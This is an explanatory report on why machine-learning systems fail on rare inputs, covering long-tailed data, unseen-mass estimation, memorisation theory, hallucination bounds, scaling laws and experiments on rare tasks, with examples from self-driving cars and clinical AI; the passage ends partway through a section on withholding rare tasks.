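# Training Data and Rare-Case Reliability in Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

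## What counts as a rare case, and why average scores hide it

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build software that tells a pedestrian from a lamp post, developers collect many labelled pictures rather than write rules. The program, called a model, then adjusts its internal numbers (its parameters) until its answers match the labels. Self-driving cars, diagnostic tools and weather forecasts now depend on such models. They usually do well on everyday inputs and worse on unusual ones, which can be the dangerous ones, such as a storm stronger than any on record or a drug reaction few doctors have seen.

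### Training data, test data and generalisation

The examples from which a model learns are its training data. Learning consists of reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers lie from the correct ones. In the notation of Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, training searches for the parameters θ that make

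(1/N) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

as small as possible, where xᵢ is one of N inputs, yᵢ its correct answer, f the model and L the loss. Each example carries the same weight, 1/N, so a kind of input that makes up a thousandth of the data makes up a thousandth of the weight.

Test data are examples that developers hold back from training and use to score the finished model. The EU's AI Act has similar definitions, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. It defines training data as data used to fit the learnable parameters, and testing data as data used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market.

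Generalisation is a model's ability to give correct answers on inputs outside its training data. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's error on the training data and its error on the test data. A small gap is good evidence that the model has learned more than the individual examples. It is weaker evidence that the model will work in deployment, because developers commonly split a single collection into training and test data. If a self-driving car's data was collected without any snow, both the training and test data lack it, and the gap can be close to zero even if the car fails every winter.

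### Three meanings of "edge case"

Engineers call unusual inputs edge cases or corner cases, but Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024) found no unified definition in their survey of the field, *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*. They adapt one from the safety engineer Philip Koopman, who defines "rare" relative to fleet size, so a situation counts if a full-scale fleet will meet it often enough for it to be a problem. BSI's British vocabulary for the sector, *Connected and automated mobility* (2023), uses "edge case" only for a single rare value, such as extremely low visibility, and "corner case" for a rare combination of values.

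*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case as an input whose probability under the training data is close to zero, regardless of how rare it is on the road. This makes sense because one earlier taxonomy lists traffic jams as an anomaly, even though the BMW and Daimler systems that take over the driving do so only in traffic jams.

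Underneath the vocabulary lie three different situations, and extra data need not help equally in all of them.

In this report, a rare case is an input of a kind that occurs only a few times in the training data. The long tail is the collection of all such kinds, which are individually rare but together make up a noticeable share of inputs. Koopman (2018) showed with a small calculation why the number of kinds in the tail matters. Suppose self-driving cars meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. If the surprises come from 100 kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, engineers who test for a billion miles will see every kind about ten times and can hope to fix them all. If the surprises come from 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, they will see only about 1% of the kinds in the same test. Fixing all of those would increase the average distance between surprises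 from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Some examples that look rare are errors. Li and colleagues distinguish rare classes, atypical members of common classes, and noise, meaning examples that look unusual because someone mislabelled them or a sensor corrupted them. A method that gives extra weight to every unusual example will also give extra weight to the errors.

An out-of-distribution input differs in kind or intensity from anything in the training data. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a car trained only on data from dry days and wet days. A damp road after rain lies between the two, and the model may treat it arbitrarily as dry or wet. A frozen road lies far outside both, and the data give no basis for any response. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish a new object in a familiar scene from a change, such as fog, that alters the whole image.

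A kind of input can be missing from a dataset because the collectors never went where it occurs, or because it is too rare to have turned up. Koopman compares the second case to a record of a million lottery tickets, which will almost certainly contain no grand prize even though grand prizes exist. The probability that the next input belongs to a missing kind is called the unseen mass, and statisticians can estimate it.

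A rare case can also be an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. When a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. But when a road worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. People, poles and signs are all common in any driving data, and the two scenes differ only in how these are arranged.

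Combinations of attributes multiply faster than anyone can collect examples of them. Six attributes with ten possible values each already give a million combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, checked which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, and found most of the pairs missing, including plausible ones such as a tiny seat. They also trained image classifiers on some pairings of attributes, such as colour and shape, and tested them on the pairings they had left out. More images of the same pairings did not improve the results, but a greater variety of pairings did. Their pictures were mostly simple and synthetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to street scenes.

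### How the average hides a failure

The average score weights every test input equally. To see what this does to rare kinds, sort all inputs into kinds z. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation*, write the average risk of a model f as

R(f) = Σ_z p(z) · r_f(z)

where p(z) is the frequency of a kind and r_f(z) is the model's average error on inputs of that kind, its conditional error. A kind on which the model always fails adds very little to the sum if its frequency is low enough.

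If a system fails on every input of a kind that appears once in 100,000 and is right 99% of the time on everything else, its average accuracy is 98.999%. Fixing the rare failure completely would raise that to 99.000%. On a test of 10,000 inputs, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points, a hundred times as much as the fix, and there is a 90% probability that the test contains no input of the rare kind. Yet at ten million uses a day, the system fails on about 100 such inputs daily, or some 36,500 a year. A team trying to raise the average would gain a hundred times as much by improving accuracy on the common inputs from 99% to 99.1% as by fixing this failure.

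For language models, the gap between testing and use is even wider. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in deployment. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical fault that one prompt in a hundred million triggers. A test of a million prompts would probably miss it, but ten billion uses would trigger it about a hundred times.

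Training minimises the same kind of average, so a model can neglect rare cases before it is ever tested. In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025) describe a healthy 23-year-old whose lungs failed after a short course of the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. The hospital's early-warning system, trained largely on lung failure due to sepsis, pneumonia and trauma, never raised an alert. They argue that if a fraction π of patients is of a rare type, those patients' influence on the model's parameters is at most π/(1 − π) times that of the common ones. This is reasonable for early training but cannot hold to the end, because once a model fits the common cases, their influence fades and the remaining errors on rare ones count for relatively more. How well the model then learns the rare cases depends on its size and on how many examples it has.

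Rare inputs are not always hard. Xia and colleagues trained a model to plan short walking routes, as a delivery robot must, on about 500 hours of street video from 30 cities. They labelled the 5% of episodes with the most unusual mix of objects and movements as rare, and the roughly 5% with the largest planning errors as hard. About 24% of the hard episodes were rare, and 14% of the rare episodes were hard. These shares are not quite consistent, since sets of nearly equal size should overlap by nearly equal fractions, but both are well above the 5% or so expected by chance. Rarity therefore raises the odds of failure, but most of the failures in this data set came from fairly ordinary scenes. This fits poorly with Koopman's view that any mistake by a sound vehicle is by definition an edge case, something on which it had too little training. A model can also fail on a common scene because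 it lacks the capacity or the information to handle it.

The obvious remedy is to score each kind of case separately. A slice is a defined subset of inputs, such as night-time pedestrians or patients over 80, that gets its own score. *The Average Patient Fallacy* proposes routinely reporting the difference between performance on common and on rare cases. The slices are hard to choose, however. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends choosing them before the test, according to the decision at stake, and publishing the worst slice's score next to the average. But the people who choose them may not know where the model is weak. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy at recognising an enlarged heart ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across the groups that patient records usually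 define, and from 0.61 to 0.92 across groups that the researchers found in the data. Part of the wider spread may reflect how common the condition was in each group, which varied from 8% to 61%.

### Harm, doubt and the operating domain

An error rate treats a wasted minute and a death alike. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which amounts to multiplying each term of the sum by the harm per failure, h(z):

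expected harm = Σ_z p(z) · r_f(z) · h(z)

In the example above, the system makes about 100,000 common errors a day and 100 rare ones. If a rare error does 10,000 times as much harm as a common one, rare errors cause about 91% of the total harm. Azhir and colleagues would have panels of clinicians, patients, economists and ethicists choose such weights and record their reasons, since specialists will disagree about how much harm a missed diagnosis does.

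A failure also does less damage if the system signals low confidence in time for a person to step in. Robotaxi companies rely on this by having the car contact a remote assistant when its confidence is low. Koopman regards knowing when to ask for help as an unsolved problem, because learned models tend to be over-confident on inputs for which they had too little training. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports the same problem in chat systems, which often give fluent but false answers to questions on obscure subjects.

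Averages can also hide failures in uncertainty estimates. Conformal prediction puts a band around each forecast and guarantees that the band contains the true value a stated share of the time. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) checked such bands for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. With a target of 90%, the bands contained the true value for only 83% of the patients with higher scores on a dementia rating scale. The shortfall averaged 6.1 percentage points across the clinical high-risk groups. It averaged zero across groups defined by sex, age, education and race, but only because errors in different groups cancelled out. For patients aged 80 and over, the bands fell about 5 points short of the target.

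Another way to avoid a failure is to keep the system away from the inputs that cause it. A system's operating domain is the set of conditions in which it is permitted to work. For vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists place, weather and time of day among the possible restrictions. If a maker excludes snow and the car respects that limit, p(z) is zero for every snowy scene. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls for evidence that the vehicle is safe inside its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Such limits work well for conditions that last for hours and cover a whole district, but they do little about sudden, local hazards, such as a mattress falling off a lorry in good weather.

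### Four ways to improve a system

What remains inside the domain, developers have to reduce by improving the model, and they have four main ways of doing so.

Developers can collect more data of the same mix. If a kind of input occurs once in 100,000, a training set of a million inputs contains about ten examples of it. Collecting ten times as much data raises that to about a hundred, but also adds nine million ordinary inputs to store, process and perhaps label. It adds no examples of kinds that the collection method excludes. *Diagnosing the Long Tail*, from Mobileye, a company that sells driving systems and has its own training tools to promote, calls more data necessary but expects diminishing returns from it on rare cases.

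Developers can collect or generate targeted data, meaning examples of the kind the system fails on. For a case that occurs once in 100,000 examples, ninety targeted examples contain as many instances as nine million random ones, but someone must first know what to look for. Xia and colleagues compared targeted and random data on a fixed set of hard episodes, where their model's planned path was initially off by 0.286 metres on average. Further training on random episodes reduced this error to 0.277 metres. Training on hard episodes reduced it to 0.230 metres but raised the average error over all episodes from 0.094 to 0.121 metres. A mixture of hard and random episodes reduced the error on the hard set to 0.217 metres and left the overall error roughly at its original level.

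By Schmidt and colleagues' definition, fog stops being a corner case as soon as foggy images enter the training data. But adding those images doesn't guarantee that the car can handle fog. Koopman warns that retraining may fail to remove a fault, as with the way robotaxis respond to stopped school buses.

Developers can enlarge the model, which adds parameters without adding examples. Badhe and colleagues conclude that scaling has mainly improved models' knowledge of common facts, although they also cite work in which larger models lost less of their knowledge of rare ones.

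Developers can also retrain the system after release on the cases it meets in use. With ten million uses a day, a kind of case that had ten examples in the original training set turns up a hundred times a day. This is the richest source of rare cases, but the failures reach users first, somebody has to notice them among 100,000 ordinary errors, and retraining can damage abilities the system already had.

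Which of these measures lowers the rate of failure on rare cases, how much does it cost, and how much does it worsen performance on everything else? The failure rate is hard to measure because a test of ordinary size will probably not contain a single example of a given rare case.

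## What theory predicts about data and rare cases

Suppose a system handles every kind of input that occurs in its training data and fails on every other kind. Its failure rate then equals the unseen mass, which is the probability that a new input is of a kind absent from the training data. This model of learning is crude, but it makes the effect of more data easy to calculate, and much of the theory of rare cases builds on it.

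### How unseen mass shrinks

Number the kinds of input 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let p_k be the probability that an input is of kind k. If developers draw n training examples at random, each one misses kind k with probability 1 − p_k, so all n of them miss it with probability (1 − p_k)ⁿ. A missing kind adds p_k to the unseen mass. The expected unseen mass is therefore

U(n) = Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ

For any single kind, the second factor shrinks quickly as the data grows. A kind that occurs once in 100,000 inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from 100,000 examples, a 5% chance for 300,000 and less than a 0.01% chance for a million. The sum shrinks far more slowly, because rarer kinds are still missing after the more common ones have appeared.

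Developers do not know the probabilities p_k, but they can estimate the unseen mass from their data. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of kinds that occur exactly once, divided by n. It works because kind k occurs exactly once with probability n·p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives Σ p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected unseen mass after n − 1 examples. If a million recorded scenes include 20,000 kinds that occur only once, about 2% of future scenes will be of kinds not in the record.

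The estimate assumes that examples are independent, but those in driving logs are not. Ten video frames of the same fallen mattress count as ten sightings, so the mattress is no longer a kind seen once and the estimate comes out too low. The estimate also depends on how finely the inputs are divided into kinds. No two street scenes match pixel for pixel, so under the finest division every scene is its own kind and the estimated unseen mass is 100%. A sensible division separates two scenes only if a system could handle one and fail on the other.

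To find out how fast the sum falls, one needs to know how the probabilities are spread. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, assume a power law, p_k = k^−α / Z, where k is now the rank of a kind from most to least common, α is greater than 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more of the total probability in rare kinds. The data will probably contain a kind if its expected number of occurrences, n·p_k, is above about 1. The boundary between seen and unseen kinds therefore lies near the rank

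k* ≈ (n/Z)^(1/α)

The kinds beyond rank k* have a total probability proportional to k*^−(α−1), which follows from integrating x^−α from k* upwards. Substituting the boundary gives

U(n) ∝ n^−(α−1)/α

With α = 2, the exponent is 1/2, so cutting the unseen mass tenfold takes 100 times as much data. With α = 1.25, the exponent is 1/5, and the same cut takes 100,000 times as much. After a million examples, the unseen mass is about 0.07% for α = 2 and about 7% for α = 1.25.

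A model may need more than one example of a kind of case before it gets that kind right. Zou and colleagues show that if it needs m examples, the boundary between the kinds it gets right and those it doesn't moves to n·p_k ≈ m, where n is the number of training examples and p_k is the frequency of kind k. Reaching any given point in the tail then takes m times as much data, but the exponent relating error to data stays the same, so each further tenfold cut in error requires the same multiple of data as before.

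Zou and colleagues checked the formula on a small network that had to return whichever of 1,000 symbols it received, with symbol frequencies following a power law. For five values of α from 1.3 to 2.1, the formula predicted exponents from 0.231 to 0.524, and they measured 0.240 to 0.550. The measured exponents were slightly higher every time, perhaps because the formula assumes infinitely many symbols. The experiment confirms the arithmetic but is a weak test of the assumptions, because in this task learning one symbol doesn't help with any other.

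### Koopman's ceiling

The same sum applies when a company test-drives its cars and fixes whatever goes wrong. Here the kinds are hazards that the car initially mishandles, and p_k is the chance of meeting hazard k in a given mile. If engineers permanently fix the car's handling of each hazard the first time a test car meets it, the failure rate remaining after n miles is Σ p_k(1 − p_k)ⁿ.

In the example from Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, all hazards are equally frequent. If there are 100 hazards, a billion test miles reduce the risk to e^−10 of its original level, and the average distance between surprises rises from 1 million to about 22 billion miles. If there are 100,000 hazards, the same test leaves e^−0.01, or about 99%, of the original risk.

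Koopman called this the "heavy tail safety ceiling" in a position paper. In the abstract, posted as *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to make cars acceptably safe by test-driving them and fixing the failures. Koopman concludes that a car must also detect surprises and stay safe while it cannot determine how to respond.

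If the 100,000 hazards were equally frequent, their combined risk would fall to a tenth of its initial level after about 230 billion miles, and would drop quickly from then on. That distance is 230 times the billion-mile test, which Koopman compares to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If the hazard frequencies follow a power law, the risk falls without a plateau, but each further tenfold cut multiplies the required mileage by the same large factor.

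It is optimistic to assume that every fix works. If an encounter leads to a successful fix only with probability s, the term in brackets becomes 1 − s·p_k, and the company needs about 1/s times as many miles to reduce the failure rate by the same amount. A fault that retraining can't remove stays in the sum permanently. Koopman adds that the world keeps changing, so new hazards appear while engineers are still fixing the old ones. Each new hazard has to cause at least one failure before anyone can fix it. If new hazards arrive at a steady rate, the failure rate levels off above zero.

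### Learning from a single example

Many of the kinds of case near the boundary occur exactly once in the data. Classical learning theory suggests caution in fitting such examples, because a model that fits every unusual example will also fit the errors. But Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that on long-tailed data a model must fit these single examples to come close to the lowest achievable error.

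Feldman defines how much a model memorises an example as the probability that the model labels the example correctly when the example is in the training data, minus the same probability when it is not. A value near 1 means that a model trained only on the rest of the data almost never labels the example correctly.

In Feldman's mathematical model there are many kinds of input. The learner does not know how common each one is, and for a large share of them it cannot predict the right label from the other kinds. The theorem then gives

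error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of once-seen examples that the model gets wrong)

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind, given that it has appeared exactly once in n examples. Such a kind may have a frequency of around 1/n and keep appearing at that rate, or it may be an outlier that will almost never appear again. A learner cannot tell which from a single example, so if it ignores the outliers, it also ignores useful examples.

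Feldman considers 50,000 training examples drawn from a population of 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of the k-th most common kind is proportional to 1/k. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A learner that fails to fit them ends up about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error. That lowest error is around 15% if there are ten possible labels.

The argument also holds when some labels are wrong. If the observed label is still more likely to be right than any other, the learner does best to memorise it, although the gain shrinks as the difference in probability narrows. This makes the problem of noise from the previous section harder, because a developer who filters out strange-looking examples to remove errors will also remove the only examples of some real kinds of case.

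More examples of a rare kind help only if the model is flexible enough to memorise them. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) studies a simplified model of film reviews with one cluster of positive reviews, one large cluster of ordinary negative reviews, and one small cluster of negative reviews full of positive phrases. The positive cluster lies between the two negative ones, so no straight line separates the classes. If the small cluster makes up 10% of negative reviews, a linear classifier gets about 5% of all reviews wrong however much data it has. A classifier that can give the small cluster its own region brings the error close to zero when the clusters are far apart.

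Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real image classifiers. They trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, giving each model a random 70% of the training images. They then compared the models trained with and without each image to estimate how much it changed the chance of correctly labelling that image and each test image. Removing one image at a time and retraining would have taken millions of runs.

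About 32% of the ImageNet training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a particular test image by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs involved 1,462 test images, 1,298 of which depended this strongly on only one training image. In most pairs, the two images looked alike.

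So the mechanism exists in real networks, and a single training example can be enough for a network to recognise a rare kind of image. But the 1,462 images are only 2.9% of the test set, and the study found no single memorised image with such a large effect on the remaining 97%. Memorisation played a much smaller role on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with little variety.

### Facts that occur once

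With language models, each kind of case can be an individual fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The rest of a text doesn't reveal a person's birthday, so a model that hasn't seen the date in training has to guess.

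Their theorem concerns base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training to be helpful or truthful. It assumes arbitrary facts, meaning that the answer to one question carries no information about the answer to another. Let the singleton rate, sr, be the share of the N training statements whose question the data answer only once. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate satisfies

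err ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance.

Good–Turing estimation explains the result, because it uses the singleton rate to estimate how much of the source material is missing from the training data. A calibrated model has to assign roughly that much probability to facts it has not learned. Nearly all the plausible candidates for those facts are false. For a person's birthday, for example, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

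Kalai and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of them wrong. The formula gives a somewhat weaker bound because it subtracts a term containing √N, where N is the number of training statements. With a million statements, that term is about 12 percentage points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of only about 8%, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. The singleton rate is a share of statements, not people, so every mention of a celebrity's birthday counts towards the total.

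More data lower this bound only if they repeat facts that had appeared once, and a larger web crawl also adds new people whom it mentions only once. One version of an earlier theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left open whether enough data could eliminate the errors, because its guarantee weakened as the data grew. Under the same assumptions, Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that a larger data set cannot by itself eliminate false statements as long as the model gives probability to statements outside its training data. A larger data set can still reduce false statements if it leads the model to generate fewer statements outside that data.

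A model can avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise responds "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it is not calibrated in their sense. They argue that the tests developers use discourage this, since most give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one.

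### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

The results so far assume that a rare example is useful once it is in the data. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) argue that ordinary examples can outweigh its effect on training. Their argument concerns end-to-end imitation learning, in which a single system learns to drive from recordings of human drivers.

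The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss on one or a few examples at a time. Many ordinary scenes have more than one correct answer. A driver may safely pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the recording shows only one choice. Even a model that correctly gives each side a 50% chance gets a push towards the left from one recording and towards the right from the next. These pushes cancel on average, but at any moment they leave the parameters somewhat displaced.

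Suppose a rare kind has probability p, and look at the one direction in which the parameters must move to learn it. Over T steps, the rare kind appears about pT times and always pushes the same way, so its signal grows in proportion to pT. The pushes from common scenes behave like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows as √T. If inputs have d dimensions, only about 1/√d of each random push falls in the relevant direction. The ratio of signal to noise is then

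pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the model to learn the rare kind, this ratio must reach some constant, so T must be at least of the order of 1/(d·p²). Encountering the kind once takes only about 1/p examples. Learning a kind that is ten times rarer therefore takes 100 times as many examples, rather than the ten times as many needed to encounter it.

When p_k follows a power law, the square halves the exponent, from (α−1)/α to (α−1)/(2α). The table shows how this changes the data needed to cut the unlearned share of inputs tenfold.

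| α | Exponent, coverage alone | Data for a tenfold cut | Exponent, with label noise | Data for a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100 times | 0.25 | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1,000 times | 0.17 | 1 million times |
| 1.25 | 0.20 | 100,000 times | 0.10 | 10 billion times |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare their rates with a classical one in which error falls in proportion to 1/T. The second column shows that much of the difference comes from the long tail alone. That part would remain even if every scene had exactly one correct answer.

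The factor d also limits the argument. The requirement 1/(d·p²) exceeds 1/p only for kinds rarer than 1/d. Ignoring constants, a kind that occurs once in 100,000 inputs needs about 10 million examples when d = 1,000. When d = 1 million, the requirement due to noise falls to 10,000 examples, and the limit is instead the wait for the kind to appear, which takes about 100,000 examples on average.

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks do worse because noise compounds from layer to layer. Even the one-layer proof has a gap, because their appendix treats noise from common scenes as accumulating throughout training in the neurons responsible for rare inputs. In the solution they construct there, those neurons stay off on common inputs, and a neuron that is off receives no update in this type of network. Noise from common scenes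 can therefore reach those neurons only while they still respond to such scenes, for example early in training.

They also describe the obstacle as a set of "fundamental information-theoretic limits", but their own construction contradicts this. Each rare input in it has one fixed label and always recurs in exactly the same form. A program that stored every rare input with its label would therefore know the answer after seeing the input once, which takes about 1/p examples. The slowness comes from the training method, not from a lack of information in the data.

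Zou and colleagues found the same halved exponent even without ambiguous labels. In their analysis, gradient descent favours frequent patterns so strongly that the number of steps needed to learn a pattern grows roughly as 1/p². But this applies to training steps on an unlimited stream of data. When they made ten passes over a fixed data set, the exponent for data stayed at (α−1)/α. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use each example once, so their analysis does not separate the number of steps from the amount of data. A developer who can make repeated passes may need more computation rather than more data, though nobody has shown this for their ambiguous labels. Whether frequent patterns interfere less with rare ones in larger models is a question for training experiments.

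As evidence that the problem is real, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law", named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. They say that error falls with the number of training examples with an exponent below 0.1, and calculate that a hundredfold improvement would take 10²⁰ times as much data. The original paper has a different figure. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss as

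L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The exponent for data is 0.28. A re-analysis, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), put it at 0.37. At 0.28, a hundredfold cut in the data term takes about 14 million times as much data, and at 0.37 about 300,000 times. Both are daunting, but they are 13 and 14 powers of ten below the figure in the essay.

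The total loss, which includes the constant 1.69, can fall with an exponent below 0.1. For a very large model, the formula gives an exponent of about 0.08 at ten billion tokens and 0.02 at 1.4 trillion. This slowdown is not evidence about rare cases, because the constant represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of learning can remove.

Long extrapolations from the formula are doubtful in any case. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller training runs and tested it on larger ones that used up to 50 times as much computation. The formula's predictions got worse as the difference in computation grew.

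The loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, averaged over all text, so it is not an error rate. If a driving model always takes the most probable option, raising the probability of the right manoeuvre from 60% to 90% lowers its loss a great deal but does not change how it drives. Where two manoeuvres are equally safe, a perfect driver would still have a high loss at predicting which one a human would choose.

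Even if loss and error were the same, the Chinchilla exponent would not show whether coverage alone or the signal-to-noise formula is the right explanation. An exponent of 0.28 follows from coverage alone if α is about 1.4, and from the signal-to-noise formula if α is about 2.3. To tell which is right, researchers would have to measure α separately and then test how quickly a model learns kinds of known frequency. The Mobileye analysis also covers only plain gradient descent, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with AdamW, which adapts the size of each parameter's updates.

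Mobileye also sells an alternative to pure end-to-end learning, and the essay ends by referring readers to the company's "Meteor agent" as a way around the problem. The essay gives a plausible reason why rare kinds of cases may need more data than coverage suggests, but the work it cites does not support the figure of 10²⁰.

### Transfer between kinds

All of these models largely rule out transfer, in which a system uses what it learned from some kinds of input to handle another. Zou and colleagues treat patterns as independent. Feldman lets an example improve predictions within its own kind, and focuses on kinds whose labels can't be inferred from the others. Kalai and colleagues study facts that follow no pattern, and Das and Srivastava assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In the Mobileye construction, the labels of rare inputs may be random. These assumptions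 are reasonable for birthdays but much less so for driving, where a car that brakes for pedestrians in coats will probably brake for one in a carnival costume.

The basic sum can include transfer. Let g_k be the probability that the system handles kind k correctly without having seen it. The failure rate from unseen kinds becomes

Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)ⁿ (1 − g_k)

With α = 1.25 and a million examples, the unseen mass is about 7%. If the system handles 99% of unseen inputs correctly, 0.07% of all inputs are both unseen and mishandled. Getting the same hundredfold reduction through coverage would take ten billion times as much data. If g_k stays constant as the data grow, transfer lowers the whole curve but leaves its slope unchanged. If broader training data also make the system better at unfamiliar inputs, failures fall faster than the power law predicts.

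That second possibility depends on the variety of the data as well as their quantity, as Uselis and colleagues found with combinations of colour and shape. Transfer can also cause harm when two scenes look alike but require different actions. A car that has learned only about fixed stop signs may confidently drive on when a road worker is holding one up.

The unseen mass, like the average score, does not measure how much harm each failure does, so a modest fall in it could remove most of the danger or very little.

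Theory does not give a value for g_k, so researchers have to measure it by withholding a kind of input from training and then testing the model on it. For example, they have trained weather models without the storms of a single ocean basin and tested them on those storms.

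## Experiments that vary training data and model size

Theory leaves open how much a model's other training helps it with a rare input, and whether frequent inputs interfere less with rare ones in a larger model. Researchers can measure both by training many models and changing one thing at a time, such as the amount of data, the frequency of a task or the number of parameters.

### Why small models lose rare tasks

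Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model can fail on rare tasks even with unlimited data. They use a formula like Chinchilla's, in which the loss is a constant plus one term for model size and one for data. Unlimited data removes only the data term, so each model has a floor below which its loss cannot fall. With the exponents of the original Chinchilla fit (0.34 for size and 0.28 for data), a model trained with the most efficient split of computation ends up with a loss about 2.2 times as far above the constant as its floor is. Since 10^0.34 is also about 2.2, a model more than about ten times larger, trained this way, gets below the smaller model's floor with a finite amount of data. Huang and colleagues quote somewhat different exponents but reach the same conclusion.

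The formula describes average loss, so it does not show which inputs the smaller model gets wrong. To find out, they trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task depends on several features of the input, some of which matter more than others. All the tasks share one layer of N neurons, and N is called the network's width. Huang and colleagues prove that the best such network represents the N features with the highest value of

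u = π · λ

where π is the frequency of the task and λ is the strength of the feature, meaning how much the task's error falls once the network represents it.

In their experiments, the strength of a task's j-th feature was proportional to 1/j². If a task occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one, its strongest feature has the same value of u as the common task's tenth feature. The network therefore needs room for about ten features of the common task before it gains anything by learning the first feature of the rare one. A task's features can go unlearned because the task is rare or because it is complicated, with its strength spread over many features.

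The trained networks behaved as predicted. Wider networks did better on rare tasks, and training the narrow ones for 1 million steps instead of the usual 100,000 did not help. Every task was simple enough for even the narrow networks to learn, so the narrow networks failed on rare tasks because of competition from other tasks.

Common and rare tasks compete through the parameter updates from each batch of examples. A task contributes to these updates only through the part of it that the network has not yet learned. If δ is the unlearned part of the common tasks and λ₁ is the strength of their strongest feature, weighted by frequency, their combined update is at most 2√(λ₁δ). A wide network can learn the common tasks almost completely, so δ becomes small and these tasks leave the rest of the network largely unchanged. In a narrow network, δ stays large, and updates from the common tasks keep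 overwriting what the network learns from a rare example.

Huang and colleagues calculate this for a single neuron that two unrelated tasks share. After one update from the rare task, G updates from the common task reduce the neuron's alignment with the rare task by a factor of about e^(−2ηG), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, about 14% of the alignment remains after 100 common updates and 0.25% after 300. With a second neuron, each task gets its own, and the network keeps what it learned from the rare task.

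### Withholding a rare task

If small networks forget rare tasks between examples, they should perform worse on those tasks when the gaps are longer, even if the total number of rare examples stays the same. Huang and colleagues tested this by withholding the rare task for G batches and then putting all the withheld examples into a single batch. With a gap of 1,280 batches, roughly 400 of the 512 examples in that batch were rare.

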